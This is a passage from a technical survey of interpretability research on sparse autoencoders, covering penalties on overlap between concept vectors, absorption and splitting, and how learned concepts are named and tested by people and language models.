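The Welch bound, which Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, apply to sparse autoencoders, gives the least overlap possible when there are more concept vectors than dimensions. For $N$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between any two satisfies

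$$\mu^2 \ge \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{N}{n} - 1\right).$$

With 16,384 concepts and 2,304 dimensions, $N/n$ is 7.11, so $\mu^2$ is at least $6.11/16{,}383 \approx 0.00037$. Some pair of concepts must therefore have an absolute cosine of at least 0.019. With 65,536 concepts, this minimum rises only to 0.020.

An angle with a cosine of 0.02 is within about one degree of a right angle, so the bound leaves plenty of room for nearly orthogonal concepts. Trained dictionaries are much further from orthogonal. In a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 concepts, Korznikov and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.354 between a concept vector and its nearest neighbour, compared with roughly 0.09 for the same number of random directions. Training therefore places concept vectors closer together than a lack of space can explain.

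Overlap also affects whether an explanation is unique. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem that a sum of at most $K$ concept vectors can be written in only one such way if $K < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$. For 16,384 concepts with the least possible overlap, the theorem covers up to 26 active concepts. If some pair has a cosine of 0.112, the average nearest-neighbour value that Korznikov and colleagues reached with their penalty, it covers at most four. Their autoencoder used 70, so the theorem does not guarantee that its descriptions are unique, though they may still be unique in practice.

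### How sparsity distorts concepts

Researchers distinguish three kinds of distortion. In absorption, a general concept stops firing on inputs that a more specific concept covers. A concept for "starts with s" might fire on most such words but not on "short", which has its own concept. In splitting, a concept such as mathematics breaks up into narrower ones such as algebra and geometry. In composition, two independent concepts such as "red" and "square" merge into "red square".

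A small example shows why absorption lowers the training loss. Suppose that ten tokens start with s, and one of them is "short". The language model represents the other nine by a unit vector $p$ ("starts with s") and represents "short" by $p + q$, where $q$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $p$. An autoencoder with two concepts could learn either $p$ and $q$, or $p$ and the mixture $c = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$, which reconstructs "short" by itself with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

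| Concepts learned | Reconstruction error | Sum of activations, ten tokens | Active concepts, ten tokens | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| $p$ and $c$ | 0 | 10.41 | 10 | 0.71 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. An L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active concepts both favour the second dictionary, whose first concept now means "starts with s, except short". In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for two concepts: at equal reconstruction, absorption lowers the L1 penalty, and complete absorption also frees a place under a top-k limit.

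The same reduction in the sparsity penalty can cause splitting. If every mathematical text belongs to a branch with its own concept, the general concept of mathematics never needs to fire. It can also cause composition, since one "red square" concept active at 1.41 adds less to the L1 penalty than "red" and "square" active at 1 each. An early essay, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that autoencoders trained with L1 may therefore learn common combinations instead of individual features.

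Some combinations of concepts may merit their own dictionary entries. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, cites an "Einstein" concept that a second autoencoder broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person", but acknowledges that "Einstein" may still be a good use of an entry.

### Penalising overlap between concept vectors

In the example, the mixture $c$ has a cosine of 0.71 with the general concept. Korznikov and colleagues expect absorption and composition to leave this mark in general, so their method OrtSAE penalises high cosines. At each training step it divides the concepts at random into $G$ groups $C_1, \dots, C_G$ and adds

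$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|C_g|}\sum_{i\in C_g}\Big(\max_{j\in C_g,\; j\neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2.$$

The penalty considers only each concept's nearest neighbour within its group, whereas the squared-cosine penalties for image explanations average over all pairs. Using groups of 8,192 avoids the more than two billion comparisons that a full search would need, and training takes 4% to 11% longer than without the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0 for the dictionary without absorption and $0.5\gamma$ for the one with it. Absorption lowers the L1 loss by $0.59\lambda$ over ten tokens, or $0.059\lambda$ per token, so it no longer reduces the total loss once $\gamma$ exceeds about $0.12\lambda$.

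Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 concepts, about 70 of them active per token, on Gemma 2 2B and on Meta's Llama 3 8B. They compared OrtSAE with BatchTopK and with the Matryoshka autoencoder, in which the first part of the dictionary must also rebuild the input without the rest. A general concept in that first part cannot leave its exceptions to specific concepts that come later. At layer 20 the results were:

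| Model and method | Explained variance | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |

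Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's activations that the autoencoder reproduces. OrtSAE lowers it by 0.007 on both models and more than halves absorption. Matryoshka lowers it by four to seven times as much but almost eliminates absorption. Its concept vectors are closer together than OrtSAE's, so less overlap does not always mean less absorption.

The composition score is weaker evidence. It measures how well a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild the concept vectors from shared parts. Random vectors would also be hard to rebuild this way, so a penalty can improve the score without making any concept more meaningful. The absorption test is more independent because it uses known facts about tokens, such as their first letters.

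Miller and colleagues penalise every pair of vectors by adding $\lambda\sum_{i<j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2$, which they estimate at each step from 1,024 randomly chosen concepts. They want to change one concept inside a language model without disturbing others. Adding an amount $\delta$ of concept $j$ to the residual stream changes a dot-product reading of concept $i$ by $\delta\, d_i\cdot d_j$, which for unit vectors is proportional to the cosine between them. This reason for orthogonality holds whether or not the concepts match human ones.

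Miller and colleagues tested the penalty on school mathematics problems by replacing the concept for one first name with the concept for another. Twelve names and 30 problems gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer in 62.2% of cases without the penalty and in 74.9% at the strongest setting, while mathematical accuracy did not change significantly. However, the penalty did not consistently keep answers closer to the original wording. Overlap was 0.763 without the penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 at the two weaker settings, and 0.773 at the strongest. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of any harm from the penalty, because the language model was fine-tuned to work with the autoencoder and may have adapted to concepts that describe its original activations less well.

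### Penalising concepts that smaller parts can rebuild

A concept can be a mixture of several others without being very close to any one of them. A sum of four perpendicular vectors, for example, has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. Levinson's MetaSAEs therefore penalises concepts that are easy to assemble from shared parts. A second autoencoder, trained alongside the first, tries to rebuild each concept vector $d_i$ from a small dictionary, and the first autoencoder pays

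$$\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i-\hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is the rebuilt vector. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a perfectly rebuilt concept contributes 1 to the average, and one with a squared error of 0.5 contributes 0.61.

On GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model with 1,280 dimensions, Levinson used 20,480 concepts and a second dictionary of 1,800 parts. At the best setting, a measure of how often concepts fire together beyond chance fell by 7.5%, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary autoencoder. Tripling the weight of the penalty, which is meant to stop concepts from firing together, made them do so more often and increased reconstruction error by 13% to 20%.

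The mean score on an automated test of whether written descriptions fit the concepts was 0.248 with the penalty and 0.230 without it, but only 51.6% of matched concepts improved. In one example, an ordinary concept for the word "too" became two, for "too hot" and for "me too". The new concepts scored 0.681 and 0.174, both below the original's 0.727, although the distinction is sensible. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error rose by 8.2% and the average description score by 8.6%, but Levinson had not trained these autoencoders to convergence.

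### Comparing activations across tokens

Jin and colleagues trace the distortions to the fact that a sparsity term looks at one token at a time. Their method, C²R, also considers how strongly a concept fires across a whole batch. Let $Z_i$ be the list of concept $i$'s activations in the batch, $j(i)$ its nearest neighbour by cosine, and $\rho_i$ that cosine, or zero if it is negative. The penalty is

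$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\big).$$

In the example with ten tokens, the correct concepts have lists of length $\sqrt{10}$ and 1, which add up to 4.16. With absorption, the lengths are 3 and $\sqrt{2}$, which add up to 4.41. Minimising the sum of lengths therefore favours the correct pair, whereas minimising the sum of activations favours absorption.

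Partial absorption is an exception. If the second concept takes over a quarter of the general concept's activation on "short", the sum of lengths is 4.12, less than for the correct pair. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum discourages absorption only above a threshold, which is 0.25 in this example, and they find that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in a trained autoencoder were above their own thresholds. Below the threshold, the method depends on $\rho_i^2$, which is zero for the correct pair because its vectors are at right angles. C²R therefore still relies on a penalty for overlap in direction, and this penalty is stronger for concepts that are often or strongly active.

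Jin and colleagues repeated their main comparison five times, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 100 active concepts per token. The output score in the next table measures how well replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions. A score of 1 means no change.

| Method | Output score | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
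| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |

C²R does not measurably reduce output quality here. Its advantage over OrtSAE in absorption is uncertain because the intervals overlap, although it also had less absorption than OrtSAE on Llama 3 8B (0.041 against 0.098). Doubling the default penalty weight reduced absorption further but lowered the output score to 0.952. The evidence on splitting is weak. An ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder already needed only 1.10 concepts on average to identify a first letter, compared with 1.04 for C²R, and all four methods had the same score on Qwen3 8B.

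### Hierarchies and bi-orthogonality

Some designs build a hierarchy of general and specific concepts into the dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an autoencoder with top-level concepts and more specific ones below them. An extra reconstruction term, computed from the top level alone, trains the general concepts to reconstruct the input by themselves, much as in Matryoshka. A bi-orthogonality penalty on the top level discourages redundancy, such as several concepts for "dog". If $e_i$ is the encoder's direction for concept $i$, the penalty pushes $e_i \cdot d_j$ towards zero for every other concept $j$.

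This condition is less strict than orthogonality because it allows concept vectors to overlap. In two dimensions, let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. The encoder directions $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1.25)$ still separate them perfectly, since $e_1\cdot d_2 = 0$ and $e_2\cdot d_1 = 0$. For related concepts such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", this condition seems better than orthogonality.

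Ordinary autoencoders partly do the same without a penalty. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the more a concept vector overlaps with others, the more its encoder direction differs from it. But like orthogonality, bi-orthogonality can hold exactly for at most as many concepts as there are dimensions, which may be enough for a top level but not for a whole dictionary. The penalty also greatly reduced the number of concepts that never fire. OrtSAE appears to increase that number. In tests by Jin and colleagues, 4.6% of its concepts were unused, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

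### Whether less overlap means truer concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts, each represented by a direction in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of these concepts belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept can be active only if its general one is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 concepts each and compared the results with the known concepts.

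Matryoshka recovered the true concepts best, although it was poor at reconstruction. Its concepts detected their true counterparts with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained on labels. Matching pursuit, a design that *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced, had the best reconstruction. It selects one concept at a time, subtracts it from the input and looks for the next in what remains, so each step explains something at right angles to the concept just removed. But it recovered the true concepts poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the directions more tightly, its reconstruction improved while its concepts became less accurate, which suggests that it had learned to exploit accidental overlaps. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the concepts are right, so a small loss in reconstruction is not a reason to reject a penalty.

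The benchmark's construction shows a danger of penalising overlap, although the benchmark did not include such a penalty. The true directions have an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.15 because there are so many of them. An autoencoder that recovered them all would have the same overlap, and pushing its directions further apart would make them less accurate. Penalties may already push directions too far apart in autoencoders trained on real models. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, C²R lowered the average nearest-neighbour cosine to 0.078, below the value of about 0.09 for random directions.

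Real language models may also have concepts that overlap in ways people do not expect. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, none trained with an overlap penalty. For each letter, they looked for the narrowest concept that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these concepts matched their letter well. The one for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the general pattern was closer to "the letter near the start".

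Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's concepts instead of a gap in a human one, which changes what an absorption score means. In one autoencoder, the concept for s missed 682 tokens that start with s, and 306 of them activated a concept for the fragment "st", which also fires on "estanding". In almost every case of absorption they studied, the absorbing concept was not a special case of the general one, and about half of its tokens did not start with the letter. A penalty that removes such overlaps could therefore make the concepts match the alphabet better but represent the model less accurately. Sparsity still played a part, because in top-k autoencoders the general concept usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed but was left out when other concepts ranked higher.

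Autoencoders trained in separate runs also learn partly different concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that some concepts have close counterparts in a second run and others have none, though many of those without counterparts are interpretable. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt for related reasons that the method can find a unique and complete list of concepts. The results in *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* are more encouraging. The paper predicts that larger autoencoders should recover a growing set of stable concepts if such a list exists, and finds this pattern in two large embedding models (models that turn texts into lists of numbers). Stability across runs would be a useful test for overlap penalties. Korznikov and colleagues report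 instead that 9% of OrtSAE's concepts had no counterpart in a BatchTopK autoencoder, against 1.5% in the comparison for BatchTopK. They treat the unmatched concepts as discoveries, but concepts that change from run to run would also lack counterparts.

### The case for single neurons

All these methods assume that the units inside a language model are too mixed to interpret directly. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Zhang and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that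 a neuron can seem to mix several concepts because human vocabulary has no word for the one pattern it detects.

If these findings hold generally, some of the distortions that the penalties repair come from the autoencoder, not the language model. In the example with "short", the model kept $p$ and $q$ apart, and the autoencoder's sparsity term merged them. Reading neurons directly avoids this merging and needs no penalty on overlap.

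The findings also matter for the choice of penalty. If a neuron has one function when positive and another when negative, a dictionary of non-negative activations needs two concept vectors pointing in opposite directions. OrtSAE and C²R hardly penalise such a pair because their penalties depend on the highest positive cosine. The squared penalty of Miller and colleagues is as large for this pair as for exact duplicates.

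However, dictionaries would still be needed even if neurons were clean. Many neurons can together represent one concept even when each has only one role, and an explanation that listed them all would be long. The autoencoders above also describe the residual stream, which adds together the contributions of many neurons. Separating that sum into a few concepts would still be a problem even if each contribution were clear.

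## Grounding learned concepts: examples, names and human tests

Training gives an autoencoder's concepts numbers but no names. Finding out what concept 4,017 stands for is a separate task. For a concept that nobody labelled, a proposed meaning should pass three tests:

- Agreement: different people who study the concept's behaviour describe the same property.
- Prediction: someone who knows only the name can tell which new inputs will activate the concept.
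- Intervention: changing the named property in an input changes the activation.

A concept can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. Suppose a unit responds to red foreheads, and every bird in a photo collection has either both a red forehead and golden feathers or neither. People might agree to call the unit "golden feathers", and the name would predict its activation on new photos of the same kind, but painting the feathers grey would leave the activation unchanged. Another unit might respond to both golden feathers and dandelions. If its strongest examples are all birds, people will agree on "golden feathers", and painting the feathers grey will lower the activation, but the name will not predict the unit's activation on a photo of a meadow with dandelions.

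People can disagree about a concept even when some of them can predict and alter its activation, because they know different things. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of "intraepithelial", a term that may be essential for a doctor and gibberish to a patient. A pathologist could use that word to predict and alter a unit's activation, while patients looking at the same images would see nothing in common.

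### Why no penalty guarantees a human meaning

Accuracy does not distinguish nameable concepts from mixed ones, as the mixtures $u$ and $v$ of golden feathers and red forehead showed. Reconstruction does not either, because replacing the decoder $W$ with $WR^\top$ undoes any rotation $R$ of the concepts $h$: $Wh = (WR^\top)(Rh)$.

An L1 penalty does distinguish them, but the result depends on how often the properties occur together. Let $a$ and $r$ be 1 when golden feathers and a red forehead are present and 0 otherwise, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get $(a+r)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-r)/\sqrt2$. Before the rotation, the sum of absolute activations is 1 for a bird with only one of the properties and 2 for a bird with both. After the rotation, it is 1.41 in either case. If a share $s$ of the birds with at least one property have both, their average before the rotation is $1+s$. The penalty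 is therefore lower for the nameable pair only if $s$ is below about 0.41, although golden feathers are just as easy to name when $s$ is higher.

Overlap penalties have a similar limit, because a shared rotation keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular and independent Gaussian activations of equal variance independent.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general result. Suppose that independent factors $z$, such as a bird's colour and size, generate a collection of images. Infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$, while making every entry of $f(z)$ depend on every entry of $z$. The same images could have come from $z$ or from $f(z)$, and a method that receives only the images cannot determine which. If its concepts match one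 set of factors perfectly, they thoroughly mix the factors in the other.

The theorem is about arbitrary data and models. Real images may have structure that favours one description, so learning without labels can still succeed, but only with assumptions that suit the data. Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing assumptions worked by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven collections of simple images. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces an average value for each concept and adds random noise to it. Most of the variants penalise dependence between concepts. Stronger penalties made the noisy values less correlated, but in all but one method they generally made the averages, which researchers normally use as the concepts, more correlated. Random starting values and settings such as penalty strength mattered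 more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out which assumptions are enough to identify the concepts in a trained network. They assume that a known number of properties generated the images and that the network's features are a linear mixture of those properties. A method identifies the properties if it is guaranteed to recover each one, though not necessarily their order or scale.

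| Method | Condition on the properties |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances and directions at right angles in the network |
| Independent component analysis | Statistically independent, at most one of them Gaussian |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis | Each changes different pixels; they may be correlated |
| Independent mechanism analysis | They change the image in perpendicular directions, and their relative effects vary between images; they may be correlated |

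The two mechanism methods also require a network that ignores changes unrelated to the properties. Disjoint mechanism analysis in effect penalises overlap in region, since it searches for directions whose gradients highlight separate pixels. Its condition holds for golden feathers and a red forehead, which are on different parts of the bird, but fails for the colour and texture of the feathers, which affect the same pixels. The extra condition for independent mechanisms excludes cases like a sky made up of a "left sky" and a "right sky". If the two halves always affect the image equally, a division into upper and lower sky fits just as well.

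In the experiments, a method's success depended on whether its assumption held. For one classifier of artificial scenes, when the properties were independent, independent component analysis scored 0.65 on a measure of recovery (1 is perfect) and disjoint mechanism analysis scored 0.37. When two properties were correlated, independent component analysis scored 0.31 and disjoint mechanism analysis scored 0.39. On the CUB birds, whose generating properties are unknown, disjoint mechanism analysis found a concept that ran from black birds to white ones.

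Even perfect recovery might not give people concepts they understand. Marconato and colleagues point out that biological processes in an apple tree cause a ripe apple's appearance, but most people know nothing about them and describe the apple as red. They therefore define interpretability relative to one person's vocabulary. Imagine that the person has a knob for each of their own concepts, and that turning a knob changes the input while the person watches the model's activations. They can transfer a name to activation $h_j$ if

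$$h_j = \mu_j\big(c_{\pi(j)}, \text{noise}\big),$$

where $c_{\pi(j)}$ is a single human concept and $\mu_j$, averaged over the noise, always rises or always falls as that concept increases. The activation must respond to one knob only, and in a consistent direction. A unit that depended only on size but jumped up and down as a bird grew would meet the first requirement and still be hard to name.

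This definition, which Marconato and colleagues call alignment, doesn't require sparsity and permits duplicates. Two units could both measure temperature, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and a person could name both. Alignment also makes units easier to name. For ten aligned yes-or-no concepts, about ten adjustments are enough to match each unit to its name. If the units are mixtures of concepts, learning the match could take up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ labelled examples.

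### What five people could name

Few models let users adjust a concept directly, so most naming starts from the inputs that activate a concept most strongly, as in the displays of the self-explaining neural network. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, studied how well people can name concepts from such inputs. They used the explanation networks of Qi and colleagues, which have five concepts per bird species, on 691 photographs of 12 species. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of concepts that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species, about two on average, and made a heatmap for each concept.

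Five annotators sorted the resulting 1,502 heatmaps, one species at a time. The interface did not group the heatmaps by the concept that produced them. Annotators formed groups that made sense to them, named the groups in their own words, and could leave out any heatmap they found confusing.

For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. Some highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background. Others were understandable but had too few similar heatmaps to form a group. Most annotators could name every part of the explanation for fewer than half of the photographs, though they could name at least one part for the vast majority.

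The annotators largely agreed on which heatmaps had a meaning. Most often all five named a heatmap, and the next most common outcome was that none did. When the researchers matched one annotator's groups with another's, an average of 78% of the heatmaps both had named fell into matching groups. The names matched less well. Weighted by the number of heatmaps, 57% of the matched groups had equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose". In 98%, the names were equivalent or one included the other, as "wing" includes "open wing".

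Only about half of the named heatmaps belonged to the most common group for their concept, so a single concept often meant several things to an annotator. This fits the same research group's later report that concepts merged different features, such as those of male and female woodpeckers.

The names could still reveal something about the classifier. With one annotator's names, the explanation for 88% of the black-capped vireos was just "eye", which might make an expert doubt that the classifier is reliable. However, the study tested only agreement. It did not test whether people could use the names to predict activations on new photographs, or whether editing a vireo's eye changed the activation.

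### Names written by language models

Sorting examples by hand is impractical for tens of thousands of concepts, so researchers usually have a language model write the names. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a common method. A language model reads the texts that most strongly activate a concept and writes a description. In a separate call, the model receives the description and ten other texts, five that activate the concept and five random ones, and must pick out the activating texts. Its accuracy is the concept's score.

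This is an easy prediction test, because a name that is far too broad can still separate activating texts from random ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem of broad and narrow names with an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets. The example uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Name | Share of activating pictures that fit the name | Share of pictures fitting the name that activate | Overlap of the two sets |
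|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who checks names only against the activating pictures will rate "animal" as highly as "pet". The overlap, which is the number of pictures in both sets divided by the number in either, identifies the right name. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring measures by removing half of a concept's correct labels or adding extra ones and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, the overlap in the table, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Scores based on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs failed.

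Human raters can be just as lenient. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) tested explanations of 60 neurons on 100 participants. The explanation "bird" sometimes scored highly for precision even though most of the images showed only heads or wings.

Researchers have since made the automated tests harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds texts that activate a similar concept but not the one in question, and has two language models check each other's descriptions. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model writes each name from examples across the whole range of activation, then predicts from the name how strongly each of 50 documents activates the concept.

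Another check is to shuffle the descriptions among the concepts. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) did this for concepts in models that control robots, using 261 video clips. The correct descriptions scored 0.76 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and shuffled descriptions scored 0.17 lower. One description was accurate, scoring 0.97, but did little to distinguish its concept from the others. Shuffled descriptions scored 0.92 for the same concept because several concepts involved similar movements of objects.

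Machine-written names score much lower in human tests that cover weak as well as strong activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers and named each neuron with five methods, giving 1,000 names. For each name, online workers marked which of 90 images showed the named thing, with two workers per image. The score was the estimated correlation between the presence of the named thing and the neuron's activation over the whole image collection. The best method averaged 0.19 and the other four averaged between 0.12 and 0.16, where 1 would be perfect.

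The winning method chooses names that fit the full range of activations. Two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, probably because they focus on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and so produce names that are too specific. The low scores do not mean that all such names are nearly worthless, because workers' errors (about 13% of marks in a pilot test) reduce the correlation, and a single neuron in an ordinary classifier may respond to several things that no short name covers. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language models to do better on the concepts of sparse autoencoders.

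One of the two language-model methods, MAIA, can generate or edit images before it describes a neuron. These images resemble the artificial inputs that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed for exciting one concept at a time. Edits can separate properties that always occur together in photographs, which the intervention test requires. But MAIA's average score was only 0.12, and describing 100 neurons cost $65 for one classifier and $116 for the other. At the lower price, describing a dictionary of 65,536 concepts would cost about $43,000.

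A name can also describe a concept's content correctly but misstate the range of inputs that activate it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while the wording stays the same. Karne selected autoencoder concepts from Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Each concept activated on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and had a machine-written name that described content. If the names were accurate, the concepts should also have activated on the Serbian versions.

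They missed the Serbian sentences up to four times as often as reworded English ones, and the Cyrillic versions up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin ones. The fourfold gap is an upper bound because Karne selected concepts that worked in English and Russian, but this selection does not bias the comparison between scripts. Someone who monitors a model with a concept called "violent content" may overlook its weaker detection in Serbian, because the name gives no sign of it.

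Sparsity and low overlap don't reliably indicate whether people can name an autoencoder's concepts. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied image autoencoders by dividing photographs into patches and having a captioning model describe each patch. A language model read the captions and activations for five photographs that strongly activated a concept, then proposed a name for it. A language model then used that name to predict the activations of patches in ten other photographs. The score for these predictions did not correlate with standard measures such as the sparsity of the activations or the similarity of the concept vectors, and those measures did not correlate with one another.

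Five of the ten photographs were strong activators and five were random, and this kind of mixture failed the checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. The lack of correlation could therefore be partly due to a weak score, although Chiaburu and colleagues did validate the score in a user study.

Some constraints seem to bring concepts closer to human ones. *Q-SENN*, in which species share features, scored 2.2 on a measure of how well features match the labelled CUB attributes, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary network. *Q-SENN* also uses CLIP to suggest names for the features. But sharing features between species does not determine which general properties the network learns.

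### Concepts that people have no word for

Every score above penalizes a concept that people cannot describe. Critics object that a network may have learned a real property that nobody has noticed, and that labeling it with the nearest familiar word hides the discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues made this point in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. Sawada and Nakamura had similar hopes for the unfamiliar concepts in their driving model.

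Zhang and colleagues give a formal reason to expect mismatches. They treat every concept as a set of examples and compare the sets that people define with the sets that activate a model's units. The unit that best detects a human concept may be better described by a different concept. In the example with six pictures, the pet neuron might be the best dog detector in its network, yet "dog" would be a poor name for it. Someone who looked for the best unit for each word on a list of familiar words would not learn that the network had grouped cats with dogs.

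The objection is strongest against fixed word lists, since grounding does not require an existing word. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues had annotators form groups before naming them, and the annotators agreed more often on the groups than on the names. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing bad machine-written names, similarly has users look for a pattern before they see the proposed name, which helps them notice what the language model missed.

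Researchers can also test whether people can predict a neuron's activation without a verbal description. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* describes a study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel in which people saw the images that activated a neuron most and least, then judged whether another image would activate it strongly. If people can do this reliably for a pattern that has no name, they can give it one.

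The hard cases are concepts whose activations people cannot predict even from examples. Such a concept might track a real property that people cannot perceive, or it might be noise, like the heatmaps on the edges of bird photographs. A biologist looking for unknown disease markers could have good reason to investigate it, but a doctor checking a diagnosis cannot use it until someone finds out what it measures.

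## Grounding by labels, and the leakage that undoes it

People can choose the concepts before training and label examples of each, which avoids having to search for names afterwards. A loss term then ties each activation to its label, so grounding happens during training. The weakness is that an activation can match its label and still carry information that the label does not contain.

### Concept labels as a loss term

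For the encoder $h$ and the rule $g$ of a concept bottleneck model, with $c_i$ as the human label for concept $i$, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(g(h(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i\big(h_i(x), c_i\big).$$

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: the encoder learns the concepts from the labels, and the rule learns the answer from the true labels. The two parts meet only at test time.
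- Sequential: the encoder learns first and then stays fixed, while the rule learns from the encoder's predictions.
- Joint: both parts learn at once from the full loss. As $\lambda$ approaches zero this becomes ordinary training, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches sequential training.

| Training | Species errors on CUB | Error in grading knee x-rays (grades 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
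| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| No concept loss | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the x-rays, the concept loss did not reduce accuracy, probably because radiologists use the ten labelled concepts to assess the grade. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, joint training closed most of the accuracy gap because it let the encoder adjust the concepts to improve the final prediction. This adjustment was not visible in concept accuracy, since all three models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong.

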